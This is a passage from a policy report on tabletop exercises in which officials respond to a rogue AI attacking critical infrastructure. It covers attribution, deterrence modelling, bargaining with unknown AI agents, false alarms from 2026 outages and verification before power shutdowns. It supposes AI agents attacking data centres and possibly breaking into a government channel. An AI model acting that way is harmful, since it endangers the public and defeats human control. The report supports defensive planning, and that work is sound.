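In the second turn, all four groups wanted to attack the AI but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by then. Some suggested asking civilians to destroy machines that could become dangerous, but others feared civilians would wreck equipment the country needed. All four groups wanted to work with China and thought a private channel set up before any crisis would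 help.

Nobody played the AI, and the scenario determined how long the attacker stayed unknown, so the exercise can't show how an AI would behave or how quickly investigators could identify it. It is better evidence of what officials would need to know before they could act. RAND's *Infinite Potential* report covers seven runs of its later "Societal Warfare" games, in which China stirred up unrest over AI and then attacked AI facilities. Players again struggled to decide who was responsible in time to respond.

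### Retaliation and bargaining without a known attacker

A threat of retaliation deters an attacker only if attacking makes punishment more likely. Meeting this condition is a familiar problem in cyber conflict. Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* describes a breach in the early 2000s, later named Titan Rain, in which hackers stole data on Army helicopters and the Air Force's flight-planning software. The United States did not retaliate because it couldn't be sure enough who had done it.

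*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models a defender who faces several possible attackers, has only unreliable evidence of who attacked, and wants to punish only the guilty one. If one attacker becomes more aggressive, the others look less suspicious and have less to fear from attacking. Suppose a government retaliates only when it is at least 75 per cent sure who attacked, and one hostile state launches eight of every ten unexplained attacks. The government will blame that state and be right 80 per cent of the time. If rogue AIs then add ten attacks that look the same, the state is responsible for only eight of every twenty, or 40 per cent, which is too few for the government to retaliate. Both the state and the AIs can then attack without much fear of punishment.

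Better detection doesn't always solve this. Baliga and colleagues found that deterrence can weaken if a defender detects more attacks that are hard to attribute, or insists on too much certainty before it responds. Committing to a retaliation plan beforehand helps, but the plan should not always be to retaliate more after every kind of clue.

Bargaining also requires knowing who the opponent is. In the first turn, a concession to China would have achieved nothing if China wasn't behind the attack. In the second turn, the participants knew AI agents were responsible but still couldn't bargain, because they didn't know what the agents wanted or how to reach them. They also wanted to know whether the attack was deliberate. If it was an accident, there might be no demand to meet, and a threat would have no effect. Even if one agent had replied, nobody could have been sure it spoke for the rest.

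Technical failures in November 2026 showed that people may suspect an attack when there isn't one. Within a week, separate faults disrupted Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency, and grounded flights across the United States. KSL's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* reports that the government found no sign of a cyberattack or a link between the failures. *Wave of global tech outages fuels online cyber-attack conspiracy fears* (2026) reports that conspiracy theories still spread online and some people in the United States and Britain panic-bought generators. Around the same time, an actual cyberattack breached an unclassified CIA system, and it was unclear who was behind it.

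A mistake would be far more serious if the response were a last-resort measure. Gruetzemacher would require verification with extremely high confidence before anyone shut down power or production on a large scale, but accepts that leaders may not get it quickly. The private channel to China that participants wanted could help, because each government could tell the other whether it was under attack too. Either could also use the channel to warn the other before a nuclear burst, provided the AI hadn't broken into it. Vermeer also recommends agreeing on plans with other countries before any crisis, so that each could act quickly against the AI on its own territory and the United States wouldn't have to act everywhere at once.
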